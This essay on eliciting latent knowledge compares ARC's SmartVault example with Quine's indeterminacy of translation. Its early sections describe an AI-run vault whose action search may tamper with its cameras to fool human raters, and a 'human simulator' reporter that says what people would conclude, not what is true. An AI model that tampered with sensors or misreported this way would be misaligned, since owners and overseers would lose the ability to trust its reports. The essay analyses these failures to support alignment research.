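# Does eliciting an AI's knowledge require a uniquely correct translation?

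## Two translation problems: an AI's knowledge and an unknown language

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its overseers cannot check for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, set out the problem under that name in a December 2021 report. Latent knowledge is information that the AI uses to produce its output but that does not appear in the output. For example, an AI that predicts what a security camera will show may have worked out that a thief will tamper with the camera, but output only a picture of an undisturbed room.

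Getting that information out looks like translation, because the AI's internal state consists of numbers and its overseers ask their questions in English. In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two complete schemes for translating a language can contradict each other while no fact makes either of them the right one. If he was right, and if his argument also applies to machines, then the question of what the AI "really knows" may have no single answer. Must there be one correct translation of an AI's internal state before we can ask it whether somebody tampered with a camera?

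### The SmartVault

The ARC report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, a further model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest. Nobody has to understand the actions, many of which are far too intricate for a person to follow.

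The weakness is that people judge only the footage. A search for good-looking footage will find action sequences that protect the diamond, but it may equally find sequences that swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the lens. Any interference that makes the readings look good regardless of what really happened is called sensor tampering. The owner could install more cameras and point them at one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras, and partly because the owner would have to buy sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own vault.

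Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show the diamond in place after a thief has taken it. To get that right, it must have represented, somewhere in its computation, what the thief does to the camera. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define knowledge, and its view is that useful work can go ahead without a definition as long as the cases are clear-cut. It proposes training a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

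Training a reporter takes examples with known answers, but nobody knows the answers in the cases that matter. The trainers therefore use easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. Its attempts at tampering are obvious to people watching, who can then supply the correct answers. The trainers hope that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in easy cases will also do so in hard ones.

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human think using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which depends on which, with a rule for how probable each value of a node is given the values of the nodes that feed into it. The human's net might contain a node for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net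 might instead have only a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. Translation is still easy enough here, because a reporter can search the points for the diamond and see which of the human's options covers that location. A reporter that translates the predictor's picture of the world into every human concept this way is a direct translator.

A reporter called the human simulator can also get the easy cases right. It ignores nearly everything in the predictor's net, picks out the footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them.

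Let *z* be the predictor's whole internal state, *v* the video, both recorded and predicted, and *a* the actions. Let *T* be the function that translates *z* into human concepts, and *H* the inference a person makes from what they see. The direct translator answers from *T*(*z*) and the human simulator answers from *H*(*v*, *a*). The trainers chose cases in which people can tell what happened, so on those cases *T*(*z*) and *H*(*v*, *a*) give the same answer to every question. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, towards either one. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 30 clips out of 10,000, the human simulator reproduces all 30 mistakes and scores perfectly, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those clips. Once a stronger AI runs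 the vault and finds a form of tampering that no person could spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Better data would rule out some faulty reporters but not all of them. A skilled person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool a colleague who is watching, and then label the clips according to what really happened. A reporter that imitates the fooled colleague would do badly on these clips. But a reporter could also imitate an ideal observer who checks for every software weakness that any human might exploit. That reporter would match the operator's labels too, and would go wrong only when the vault's AI exploits physics unknown to humans. Christiano and colleagues consider further remedies and find a possible failure for each one, although they regard some of those failures as far from certain. They reject any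 proposal that could fail because they are looking for a method that works in the worst case. Their argument does not establish how often real networks would learn the human simulator.

### Quine's field linguist

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how a linguist could translate the language of a people no outsider had met, with no interpreter or related language to help. He called this radical translation. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

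The linguist cannot test the guess very well by listening for more remarks. A speaker who sees a white rabbit may say the word for rabbit, white or animal, but is unlikely to say all three, so the linguist cannot tell how the words overlap. He has to ask "Gavagai?" in situations he chooses and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. This requires him to recognise when the speaker is saying yes. In Quine's story the usual replies are "Evet" and "Yok", and the linguist works out which is which partly by repeating the speaker's statements back to him, assuming that people mostly agree with what they have just said.

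Quine used this procedure to define a technical substitute for meaning. The stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, is a pair of classes, one containing all the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and the other all those that would prompt dissent. A stimulation prompts assent if the speaker would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation and then assent to it after this one. This test excludes sentences the speaker would have agreed to anyway, such as a remark that somebody is off tracking a giraffe, which he may accept all day whatever is in front of him. Quine also specified that the stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye (and their counterparts for the other senses) and not rabbits, since a good enough counterfeit rabbit prompts assent just as a real one does.

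Speakers' background knowledge affects stimulus meanings and is hard to separate from them. Quine imagined a local fly found near rabbits. Natives who see the fly near a twitch in the grass will assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who has never heard of the fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Such discrepancies are few for "Rabbit" but pervasive for "Bachelor", because the sight of an unmarried friend's face prompts assent and people have different friends. An observation sentence is one that competent speakers accept or reject on the spot from what they are currently sensing, so its stimulus meaning hardly varies between speakers. Quine treated this as a matter of degree, with "Red" near one end, "Bachelor" at the other, and "The tide is out" close enough to "Red" to count as an observation sentence. He thought that observation sentences can be translated with only the ordinary uncertainty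 of generalising from samples, so that there is a fact about whether "Gavagai" matches "There's a rabbit", even if the linguist gets it wrong.

Most sentences are not like that, and to translate them the linguist needs what Quine called analytical hypotheses. He cuts the utterances he has heard into short recurring pieces and guesses which English word or construction, such as the plural, each piece matches. From these pairings he can build a translation manual that covers every sentence, including the countless ones he could never test by pointing. The pairings have to agree with the evidence from assent and dissent, but they go well beyond it, so rival manuals can fit the same evidence.

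Inside longer sentences, the word "gavagai" might be true of rabbits, of brief temporal stages of rabbits, or of undetached parts of rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist can point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he has also had to guess which native expression means "is the same as". The speaker's answers show that gavagais are whole rabbits if he translates that expression as "is the same as", but rabbit stages if he translates it as "is a stage of the same animal as". He can therefore change his translation of "gavagai" and still fit the same answers by adjusting another part of the manual.

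Quine thought that the evidence leaves the translation of whole sentences open too. His thesis is that translation manuals can be "compatible with the totality of speech dispositions, yet incompatible with one another". By speech dispositions he meant everything that speakers would say or agree to under any possible stimulation, so no further fieldwork could decide between the manuals. He gave no example of two rival manuals for a real language, explaining that writing the second would mean redoing the entire translation from scratch. The thesis therefore rests on an argument about what evidence could ever settle, and the rabbit example illustrates it. He thought that linguists could still translate by choosing a manual on practical grounds.

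### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Underdetermination means that the available evidence does not settle which of several answers is true, though one of them may be. Suppose camera footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. The diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and left a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage fits both possibilities, but there is a fact about whether the diamond is in the room.

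Indeterminacy means that no fact settles which of several translations is right, even given all possible evidence. Quine thought the choice between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" as translations of "gavagai" was indeterminate in this sense. In his view, there is no hidden truth about what "gavagai" picks out for the linguist to be ignorant of.

In 1968, the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no worse off than the rest of science. Evidence never determines a unique theory in physics either, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine accepted the parallel up to a point but argued that translation faces a further problem. Even if we take one complete theory of nature as true, and so settle every physical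 fact, two translators who both hold that theory can still disagree about a foreign speaker. One might credit him with their own physics and the other with an odder theory that predicts the same observations, and both accounts would fit everything he would say or do. Quine held that where the physical facts don't settle a question, there is no fact of the matter, so he concluded that neither translator is right.

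That argument depends heavily on the assumption that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about behaviour. Someone who thinks that what happens inside the speaker's head also matters can accept everything Quine wrote about fieldwork and still reject his conclusion. This was mostly a dispute of principle when the speakers were people, but a neural network's internals are stored in a computer file that researchers can examine.

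In the SmartVault example, the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator appears to be a case of underdetermination. Both fit the training data, but only the direct translator gives a true answer when the diamond is gone. The choice would involve indeterminacy only if several functions had a fair claim to be the direct translator and still disagreed. Christiano and colleagues do not rule this out. They believe that there should be some correct reporter, which they describe as a combination of two links, one from the predictor's net to reality and one from reality to the human's net. But they concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely how to specify the functions involved, "or even why we should expect them to exist".

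### How far the two cases match

The reporter corresponds to Quine's linguist, and the predictor to the native speaker. The function *T* corresponds to a translation manual, with states of the predictor in place of foreign sentences. The evidence is also similar. The linguist pairs what the speaker says in front of a rabbit with what he himself would say there, and the reporter is trained on pairs of the predictor's state during a clip and what a person says about the same clip.

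Quine matched sentences by the stimulations that prompt assent, and he counted a counterfeit rabbit along with the real ones. If the sentence is "The diamond is on the pedestal" and the stimulations are videos, a reporter that assents after exactly those videos that would prompt a person to assent has captured the sentence's stimulus meaning perfectly, but it is also the human simulator that ELK is trying to avoid. The evidence Quine thought sufficient for translating observation sentences is therefore not enough for the SmartVault, where the danger lies in convincing counterfeits.

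The first of two important differences between the cases is that overseers can inspect the AI's internals. Quine deliberately set aside the inside of the speaker's head. He wrote that looking there "would be inappropriate even if feasible", because he was after a language that a community shares and not one person's wiring. A reporter works from the predictor's internal state, and researchers can also change that state and watch what follows. This gives them a great deal of evidence that the linguist never had, but it is less clear whether that evidence singles out one translation. Quine granted that a bilingual's way of matching two languages must be somewhere in his nerves, but answered that another bilingual could have an incompatible matching in his own nerves and still speak both languages in just the same way. Christiano and colleagues raise a more practical worry about interpretability,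 the field that tries to read a network's workings directly. When a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internals, researchers still need a rule for deciding which reading is correct, and a sufficiently elaborate reading can itself contain the structure they hoped to find in the network.

The other difference is that the AI may already have learned human language. Quine's linguist begins with no words in common with his informant, whereas an AI trained on human text may predict very well how people use the word "diamond". Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms in it. A wrong answer is then much less likely to come from the model not knowing what a diamond is. But the answer may still not be honest, because a human simulator depends on the same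 skill. Christiano and colleagues remark that as language models grow harder to understand, it becomes less clear whether the models are using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say. The closest parallel in Quine is again the bilingual, who can argue with the natives on equal terms but must still rely on analytical hypotheses to write a translation manual.

People who have noticed the resemblance between the two problems draw opposite conclusions from it. Sceptics argue that if no fact makes one translation of the AI's internal state correct, there is nothing determinate that the AI knows and is failing to tell us. On this view ELK is ill-posed, and better training methods cannot help because there is no right answer to find.

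The pragmatic reply is that safety only requires answers good enough for the decisions that depend on them. Several incompatible translations may all be acceptable, as long as the owner would learn from any of them that the diamond is gone when it is.

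## Which questions the indeterminacy of translation reaches

Whether the owner would learn from every rival translation that the diamond is gone depends on how the translations differ. Two translation manuals can differ on which objects the words in a sentence stand for and still agree on what the whole sentence means. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. They can also differ on the whole sentence, so that one manual's translation of it is true and the other's is false. This is holophrastic indeterminacy ("holophrastic" means treating a sentence as a single unit). Quine's early account did not clearly separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he thought there was a "trivial proof" of the inscrutability of reference, but in late work he called holophrastic indeterminacy a "conjecture".

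The rabbit example illustrates only the inscrutability of reference. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers took "gavagai" for the foundation of his doctrine and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving the example. He pointed out that "Gavagai" translates well enough as a one-word sentence. Speakers would assent to "Rabbit" and "Rabbit stage" in the same situations, so the choice between them matters only if the linguist asks what the word denotes. Quine also gave a real example, Japanese classifiers, which are small words that accompany numerals. A translator can read the same Japanese phrase as "five oxen" or as "five head of cattle", and the number of animals is the same on both readings.

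### Swapping the objects and keeping the answers

Quine's general argument for inscrutability uses a proxy function, a rule that gives every object a proxy that no other object shares. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's recipe, in which the translator makes each name stand for the proxy of the thing it used to name, and each predicate true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of. Quine suggested that a physical object's proxy could be the rest of space and time, so that a dog's name would stand for the whole universe apart from the dog. Reynolds uses a smaller example, in which London's proxy is Mount Everest, Everest's is the moon and the moon's is London.

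The same can happen in the vault. Let *f* send the diamond to the pedestal, the pedestal to the camera, the camera to the diamond, and everything else to itself. Let *f*⁻¹ be the inverse, which sends each proxy back to the original object. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor's internal state contains something with the structure of the sentence "The diamond is on the pedestal". Its parts have the following readings under an ordinary manual and a proxy manual.

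| Expression | Ordinary manual | Proxy manual |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "the pedestal" | the pedestal | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "*x* is on *y*" | *x* is on *y* | *f*⁻¹(*x*) is on *f*⁻¹(*y*) |

These steps show when the sentence is true according to the proxy manual:

1. The sentence is true exactly when "is on", in its new sense, holds between whatever "the diamond" names and whatever "the pedestal" names.
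2. In the proxy manual, those are the pedestal and the camera, in that order.
3. "Is on", in its new sense, holds between the pedestal and the camera exactly when *f*⁻¹(the pedestal) is on *f*⁻¹(the camera).
4. *f*⁻¹(the pedestal) is the diamond, and *f*⁻¹(the camera) is the pedestal.
5. So the sentence is true exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal.

These steps also work if a thief has taken the diamond, in which case the sentence is false under both manuals. The changes to the names and the predicate cancel out in every sentence about the vault. Words like "not" and "and" only combine truth values that already match. "Somebody" also preserves truth values, because as *x* runs through all objects, so does *f*⁻¹(*x*). In the proxy manual, "Somebody tampered with the camera" is about the diamond, but the new sense of "tampered with" links a person to the diamond exactly when that person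 tampered with the camera. Both manuals therefore give the same answer to any yes-or-no question about the vault.

This result requires the rule to be one-to-one and the predicates to shift along with the names. A rule that gave the diamond and a glass replica the same proxy would lose the difference between them. A translator who changed the names but not "is on" would wrongly report that the pedestal is on the camera.

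Quine discussed an example of Gilbert Harman's in which one expression keeps its old sense. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number after zero has only the number just before it as a member, so 3 is not a member of 5. The two versions agree on all ordinary arithmetic but disagree about "3 ∈ 5", because "∈", the sign for membership, keeps its usual sense while the sets that represent the numbers change. A proxy function would have reinterpreted "∈" as well, removing the disagreement. Quine added that "3 ∈ 5" counts as nonsense until someone chooses one of these constructions, so the versions disagree only over a sentence that arithmetic had no use for.

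Reynolds doubts that a proxy manual fits the evidence as well as an ordinary one. Someone who came to believe that Mount Everest had never existed would still agree that London is foggy, but would stop agreeing that London's proxy stands in for a foggy place. The proxy version also permits extra inferences, such as that London has a proxy. Reynolds concludes that Quine's argument should not persuade anyone to give up the ordinary view of reference. This dispute matters little to the owner of the vault, because he grants that the two versions have the same truth values, and if his objection succeeds, there are fewer rival manuals to worry about.

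On Quine's view, the owner's question about the diamond is definitely about the diamond. *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) explains that Quine took his own language at face value, and within it the claim that "rabbit" refers to rabbits is trivial. Reference is indeterminate only when someone translates another speaker's words. It may be indeterminate which part of the predictor's state stands for the diamond, but the proxy example shows that reporters can match the diamond to different parts and still give all the same answers.

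### The case for indeterminacy in whole sentences

Holophrastic indeterminacy would be much more serious for the owner. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the same sentence can be true in one translation and false in another. If that happened to "Somebody tampered with the camera", one reporter could answer yes and another no, and neither would be wrong.

Quine regarded observation sentences as largely safe from indeterminacy, and truth functions as fairly safe too. Truth functions are words like "not", "and" and "or", which make the truth of a compound sentence depend only on the truth of its parts. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, quotes a late passage in which Quine says a linguist can identify truth functions by comparing when speakers assent to a compound with when they assent to its parts. If they accept the compound when and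 only when they accept both halves, the connecting word is probably "and". All of this depends on recognising assent. George argues that Quine never managed to explain what assent is in a way that met his own requirement that anyone be able to observe it.

For other sentences, Quine's best-known argument is about translators who could credit a foreign physicist with either of two contradictory theories, A and B, that fit every possible observation. In the 1970 paper he considers three outcomes. One theory might give much shorter and more direct translations, which would be a reason to choose it. Both might require translations so tortuous that the translator decides the physicist believes neither, or has no coherent theory at all. Indeterminacy arises only if A and B work about equally well, each with some awkward paraphrases in different places. New data cannot then decide between them,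 because both theories predict the same data. Questioning the physicist cannot decide either, because the translator would have to interpret the answers.

How far the indeterminacy extends depends on how much the observations leave open. Quine accepted that readers who think observations leave only the most speculative physics open need admit indeterminacy only in translating that physics. He thought it extended to "ordinary traits of ordinary bodies", which presumably include the location of a diamond. But he offered this as his own opinion and left readers to consider how much more anyone could prove.

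The argument has lost some of its force since then, partly because Quine himself had second thoughts. Every theory has trivial rivals that differ only in vocabulary, but the argument needs a rival that redefining terms could not turn back into the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1975 Quine called it "an open question" whether a complete theory of the world would have such a rival. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later almost gave up the claim that the rivals contradict each other. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (Raatikainen 2005) quotes Quine saying in 1979 that he no longer liked the argument where one of the theories is the translator's own. In that case he would prefer the translation manual on which the foreigner agrees with the translator.

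The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also identifies a gap in the argument. A good translation presumably has to preserve the links between sentences and stimulations, and also the links between sentences that make a speaker who accepts one more or less likely to accept another. Quine did not prove that two manuals could preserve both kinds of link and still differ. Bostrom thought that nobody had yet produced a good argument for or against the thesis, and he guessed that there is some indeterminacy but probably not much.

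Raatikainen thinks that Quine's main reason for the thesis was simpler. People learn a language by observing how others use it, so a word's meaning cannot go beyond what can be observed in its use, and observable use probably fits more than one translation manual. Raatikainen criticizes the claim that meaning cannot go beyond use. He appeals to semantic externalism, developed by Saul Kripke, Hilary Putnam and others, which holds that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as on what the speaker knows or would say. In Putnam's example, people on a distant planet use "water" just as we do, but for a different liquid that looks the same. Before modern chemistry, the two populations would have said the same things in the same circumstances. Raatikainen argues that it would still be a mistake to translate one "water" by the other, so there is a fact about translation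 that use does not reveal. "Diamond" seems to work the same way, since a customer who can't tell a diamond from a good imitation still wants a diamond. Raatikainen concedes that externalism does not rule out indeterminacy, although it leaves less room for it.

Raatikainen reports that Roger Gibson, a leading expositor of Quine, agreed that a plausible causal theory of reference would undermine the thesis but thought that such theories faced unbearable problems. George's account suggests a more basic reply on Quine's behalf. Externalists treat reference much like fatherhood, a natural relation that holds between two people whether or not anybody knows about it. For Quine, however, to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is only to adopt a manual that pairs the word with "rabbit", so nothing in the surroundings could make one manual correct independently of how well it works. This reply is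 consistent, but it will probably convince only people who already share Quine's view of reference, which George himself says Quine assumed more than he defended.

### Where the tampering question falls

"Somebody tampered with the camera" is not an observation sentence for a person watching the feed. If the thief has done a good job, the feed looks the same as on a quiet night, and nothing on the screen prompts the viewer to agree. Viewers' answers also depend on what else they know. A guard who has just heard a ladder scrape against the wall may say yes, while a colleague watching the same picture suspects nothing. The sentence is therefore closer to "Bachelor" than to "Red" on Quine's scale.

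For anyone standing inside the vault, though, "The pedestal is empty" and "There's a photograph in front of the lens" are about as observational as sentences get, and Quine's argument does not require anyone to be there. In the 1970 paper he defined all possible observations by pairing every observation sentence with every date and place, and counting each result as true or false whether or not an observer was present. So "The pedestal is empty", said of the vault at three in the morning, reports a possible observation even if nobody opens the door until noon. Quine said that all this evidence together could not decide between translation manuals, and the camera footage is a tiny part of it.

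The wider evidence distinguishes two sentences that a reporter might confuse, "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "The cameras will show a diamond on the pedestal". On most nights both are true. Only the second is true when a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens, and only the first is true when somebody paints over the lens and leaves the diamond alone. If the diamond is there, a person who opens the vault and reaches out will touch it, and a scale under the pedestal will register its weight, but neither follows if the cameras will merely show a diamond.

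Even if there is a fact about where the diamond is, there may be no fact about which English sentence matches a given part of the predictor's state. But suppose researchers could look at that state on many nights, including some when a photograph hid an empty pedestal. They might find one part that changed whenever the diamond left and another that changed only when the camera's picture did. A reporter that said "The diamond is there" based on the second part would be mistranslating it, and anyone could show this by opening the vault on a night when the photograph hid an empty pedestal. The human simulator's error has the same effect. The training examples don't expose it, although additional sensors might supply a few that would. The choice between these two translations is therefore mostly a matter of underdetermination.

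Putting "it will look on camera as if" in front of every sentence about the vault would not rescue the mistranslation. A Quinean might propose this as an adjustment to the rest of the manual, like the linguist's retranslation of "is the same as". It would turn "A visitor will touch the diamond" into a prediction about footage of a visitor touching a diamond, which seems to remove one awkward consequence. But the new manual mistranslates "not". If somebody has painted over the lens, it doesn't look on camera as if the diamond is there or as if it is missing. The manual would make "The diamond is there" and "The diamond is not there" both false, so it would fail on one of the words that Quine thought a translator could pin down fairly well. It would also fail as soon as the owner walked in and saw the empty pedestal while the feed still showed a diamond.

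For true indeterminacy to remain, two manuals would have to give opposite answers about tampering in some case. Both would also have to fit every observation that anyone could have made in or around the vault on any night, handle "not", "and" and "or" correctly, and preserve the links between tampering and its consequences. No other fact could favour either manual, including facts about the predictor's internals or about what its states respond to in the world. Externalists would count what the states respond to as relevant to translation and Quine would not, so the conditions are easier to meet on his view.

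Quine's argument from physics requires a very unusual kind of theft, one that leaves no observable trace anywhere. Replacing the diamond with a replica that no test of the stone could distinguish from it would not be enough, because the real diamond would still be somewhere else, and a person in the right place at the right time could have seen it leave. Even if the theft left no trace, Quine would have said that there was a fact about whether it had happened. As George notes, he was a realist about the hidden workings of nature and held that a clear hypothesis about them is true or false even if observation never settles it. But a translator might then be free to credit the predictor with believing in the theft or with not believing in it, since both translations would match every observation.

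A smaller kind of indeterminacy is more likely to remain. Bostrom distinguishes the large-scale indeterminacy that Quine had in mind from "microindeterminacy", which affects only fine details of meaning, such as whether a borderline animal counts as a reindeer. "Tampered" has borderline cases too. Suppose the vault's AI turns the camera a few degrees to see the diamond more clearly, and this also moves the door out of the frame. This might count as tampering under one manual but not under another, although translations under both would say that the camera has moved, that nobody can see the door and that the diamond is on its pedestal.

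## Quine's practical standards for choosing a translation

A linguist who accepts that no fact settles which translation manual is correct still has to choose one to talk to people. *Word and Object* describes how the linguist narrows the choice, and Quine insists that analytical hypotheses are not "capricious". He denied only that the reasons for preferring a manual show that it is uniquely correct. The pragmatic reply to the ELK problem relies on the same distinction, since it requires only a reporter that is good enough to use and leaves open whether any reporter is uniquely correct.

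### How the linguist settles on a manual

The linguist can get four kinds of result by asking speakers whether they assent to or dissent from sentences. He can translate observation sentences, and he can translate truth functions. He can recognise sentences that speakers accept, or reject, whatever they are sensing. He can also find out whether a speaker treats two sentences alike, accepting both or neither in every situation, even if he cannot translate either. He begins guessing at analytical hypotheses long before this work is finished, and the guesses help him choose what to ask. Without them he would have almost no way of telling which pairs of non-observational sentences to compare. A good translation manual fits all four kinds of result. For example, if speakers accept a sentence whatever they are sensing, its English translation should be a sentence that English speakers accept whatever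 they are sensing.

Quine did not require a manual to meet his standards in every case, and he would tolerate more exceptions in a neater one. He imagined a sentence that a whole community believes so firmly that no experience would shake it, and a manual that translates it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate", which English speakers don't believe. The linguist may keep this translation only if avoiding it would make the manual much more complicated. Otherwise he should suspect the manual. Quine wrote that "banal messages are the breath of life" for translation theory, and he thought that the more absurd the beliefs a manual attributes to people, the more likely it is to be a bad one.

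Philosophers call this preference for sensible beliefs the principle of charity. Quine defended it on the grounds that, beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. For example, the Spanish sentence "No hay nada" means "There is nothing" but contains two negative words. A sensible translator would treat "no" and "nada" as two halves of a single negative rather than credit Spaniards with a peculiar logic in which two negatives don't cancel out.

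Linguists also choose translations for convenience. If one native expression is short and another is long, they will translate the short one as "rabbit" and the long one as "rabbit part", because they assume that people tend to have simpler words for conspicuous whole things. Quine did not object to this rule as long as nobody mistook it for a law about how people speak. A person must also be able to write down and use the manual, so it needs a limited stock of words and rules. The linguist first divides the language into parts for convenience, but he then comes to prefer translations whose parts correspond to those of the original, so the division becomes one of his aims.

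These standards can conflict. In *Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (1987), Quine asked how a translator should weigh grotesque beliefs against grotesque grammar, and he saw no hope of reducing the choice to a formula. Bostrom thinks Quine's own account answers more of this question than Quine admitted. Quine rejects both odd beliefs and overcomplicated grammar as bad psychology, so the translator should ascribe whatever beliefs and meanings these people could most plausibly have, given all the evidence. Dolan (1967) had already objected that Quine's list leaves out much of the evidence relevant to judging a manual, so indeterminacy does not follow from it. Quine's position requires only that two conflicting manuals could fit all possible evidence equally well, with no other manual fitting it better. His practical standards might then still lead a linguist to choose one, but they would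 not make the other wrong.

### Success in conversation and negotiation

A linguist can test a draft translation manual by using it to talk with people. Quine counted smooth conversation and successful negotiation as signs that the manual was working well. If people look astonished or bewildered, or give answers that seem irrelevant, something is probably wrong with it. Problems may not show up right away. The linguist might translate two sentences as closely related in meaning, find that speakers do seem to use them that way, and continue the conversation without trouble until a reply makes no sense. He then has to work out how far back he went wrong.

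Quine's late book *Pursuit of Truth*, excerpted in the course handout *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), gives three tests of successful communication: how smoothly conversation goes, how often the linguist can predict people's verbal or nonverbal reactions, and whether what people tell him is coherent and plausible. On this account, translation manuals are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong.

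This is compatible with a warning in *Word and Object*. Quine wrote there that when translations that cannot be checked cause no trouble, this is no evidence for the manual, because "mishap is impossible". Where a manual could fail in conversation, success is a reason to trust it. But if two manuals would do equally well in every conversation, success is no reason to prefer either.

By 1987 Quine was presenting this as good news. He said that indeterminacy means there are many acceptable translations, so his thesis did not lead to nihilism. A good manual fits every checkpoint, his term for a situation that two people share and in which one can judge the other's words. "What does not surface at any checkpoint can do no harm," Quine concluded. But he added that the linguist should stick to one manual, because two manuals that each work perfectly well alone may produce nonsense if he switches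 between them from sentence to sentence.

Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, argued that practical success would probably leave only one translation manual eventually. He treated a belief as a set of possible brain states. Two people may assent to the same sentence while in different brain states, because they understand it differently. Each predicts what the other will do by imagining how he himself would act if he accepted the same sentences. Because their brain states differ, some of these predictions will fail, even if each knows every sentence the other accepts. Darmstadter expected people to drift towards a shared understanding, which would let them predict one another better. He thought a community of bilinguals would likewise come to share one system of translation.

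Darmstadter admitted that his arguments were far too weak to establish this definitely. Their weak point is the step from brain states to actions, because people in different states may still act alike. Quine's rival manuals are supposed to fit everything people would do, in which case no prediction based on them would fail. But Darmstadter's argument gives some reason to think that a manual should help us predict what people do as well as what they say, which is harder than achieving fluent conversation.

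Bostrom objects that usefulness is a poor guide to whether a translation is correct. He imagines a program that translates German into excellent English but puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. Every translation is wrong, but the program would make its inventor rich, since a secretary could delete the extra words. Similarly, a reporter that always gave the opposite of the true answer would be very useful to anyone who knew it did this. Usefulness can also depend on things unrelated to meaning, such as whether people already know the manual.

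### Two standards for talk about belief

ELK is a problem about what an AI knows, and Quine had doubts about talk of knowledge even when it concerned people. In section 45 of *Word and Object*, "The Double Standard", he began with reported speech. If a guard says something about a vault and a colleague reports it in his own words, how far the colleague may depart from the original depends, according to Quine, on why he is reporting it. The report has to preserve the features of the guard's remark that matter to the listener, so the same paraphrase might count as accurate on one occasion and inaccurate on another.

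Reports of belief are looser still, because there is usually no spoken sentence to compare them with. Quine described them as a kind of acting. We imagine ourselves in the other person's state of mind and say what would be natural for us in that state. We do this even for a mouse, which has no words. Such reports can be more or less faithful, but he thought there was no strict standard of faithfulness. In his view, even someone who knew all the circumstances and the purpose of a report sometimes could not say whether it was true.

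Quine therefore proposed one standard for fundamental science and another for everything else. A scientist describing the ultimate structure of reality should mention only the physical make-up and behaviour of organisms, not their beliefs. For other purposes, Quine accepted talk of beliefs and agreed that people could not manage without it.

By the first standard, a complete description of the vault's predictor would list the numbers in its network and the footage it forecasts, without mentioning knowledge. The owner who asks whether the predictor knows about a theft is using the second standard, which Quine allowed. Whether an answer is good then depends on the owner's purpose. The owner needs to tell a diamond from a picture of a diamond, so a report that blurs that difference is bad, however natural it sounds. This is probably the strongest support Quine offers for the pragmatic reply,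 but it gives the owner no way to find out whether a particular reporter preserves the difference.

### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis on rival interpretations

Three later philosophers took up Quine's problem, and each was less troubled by it than he was. Quine's student Donald Davidson replaced the translator with an interpreter who constructs a theory of what each of a speaker's sentences means. The interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together, and can often offset a change in one with a change in the other. Davidson accepted that this leaves several equally good interpretations, and he compared them to temperature scales. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees Celsius and one that reads 68 degrees Fahrenheit give the same temperature, so the different numbers don't mean that there is no fact about how warm the room is.

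Davidson thus concedes that interpretation is not unique but denies that anything important is lost. His comparison with temperature scales works well for proxy functions, where a systematic change of objects leaves every answer the same. It is less convincing for holophrastic indeterminacy, in which two manuals give a sentence opposite truth values, because switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes whether today is warmer than yesterday. The human simulator also cannot count as a second scale, because it reports that the diamond is safe both when the diamond is on its pedestal and when a perfect picture has replaced it. No conversion formula could recover the difference from those reports.

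Daniel Dennett illustrated indeterminacy with a small crossword puzzle that has two complete solutions. Both fit all the clues and crossing letters, so there is no answer to which is the real one. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, and he accepted that two different sets of beliefs could in principle do this equally well. But even a tiny puzzle like this is hard to construct, and each extra crossing word makes a second solution less likely. He therefore thought that someone who finds one good solution to a large puzzle can assume it is the only one.

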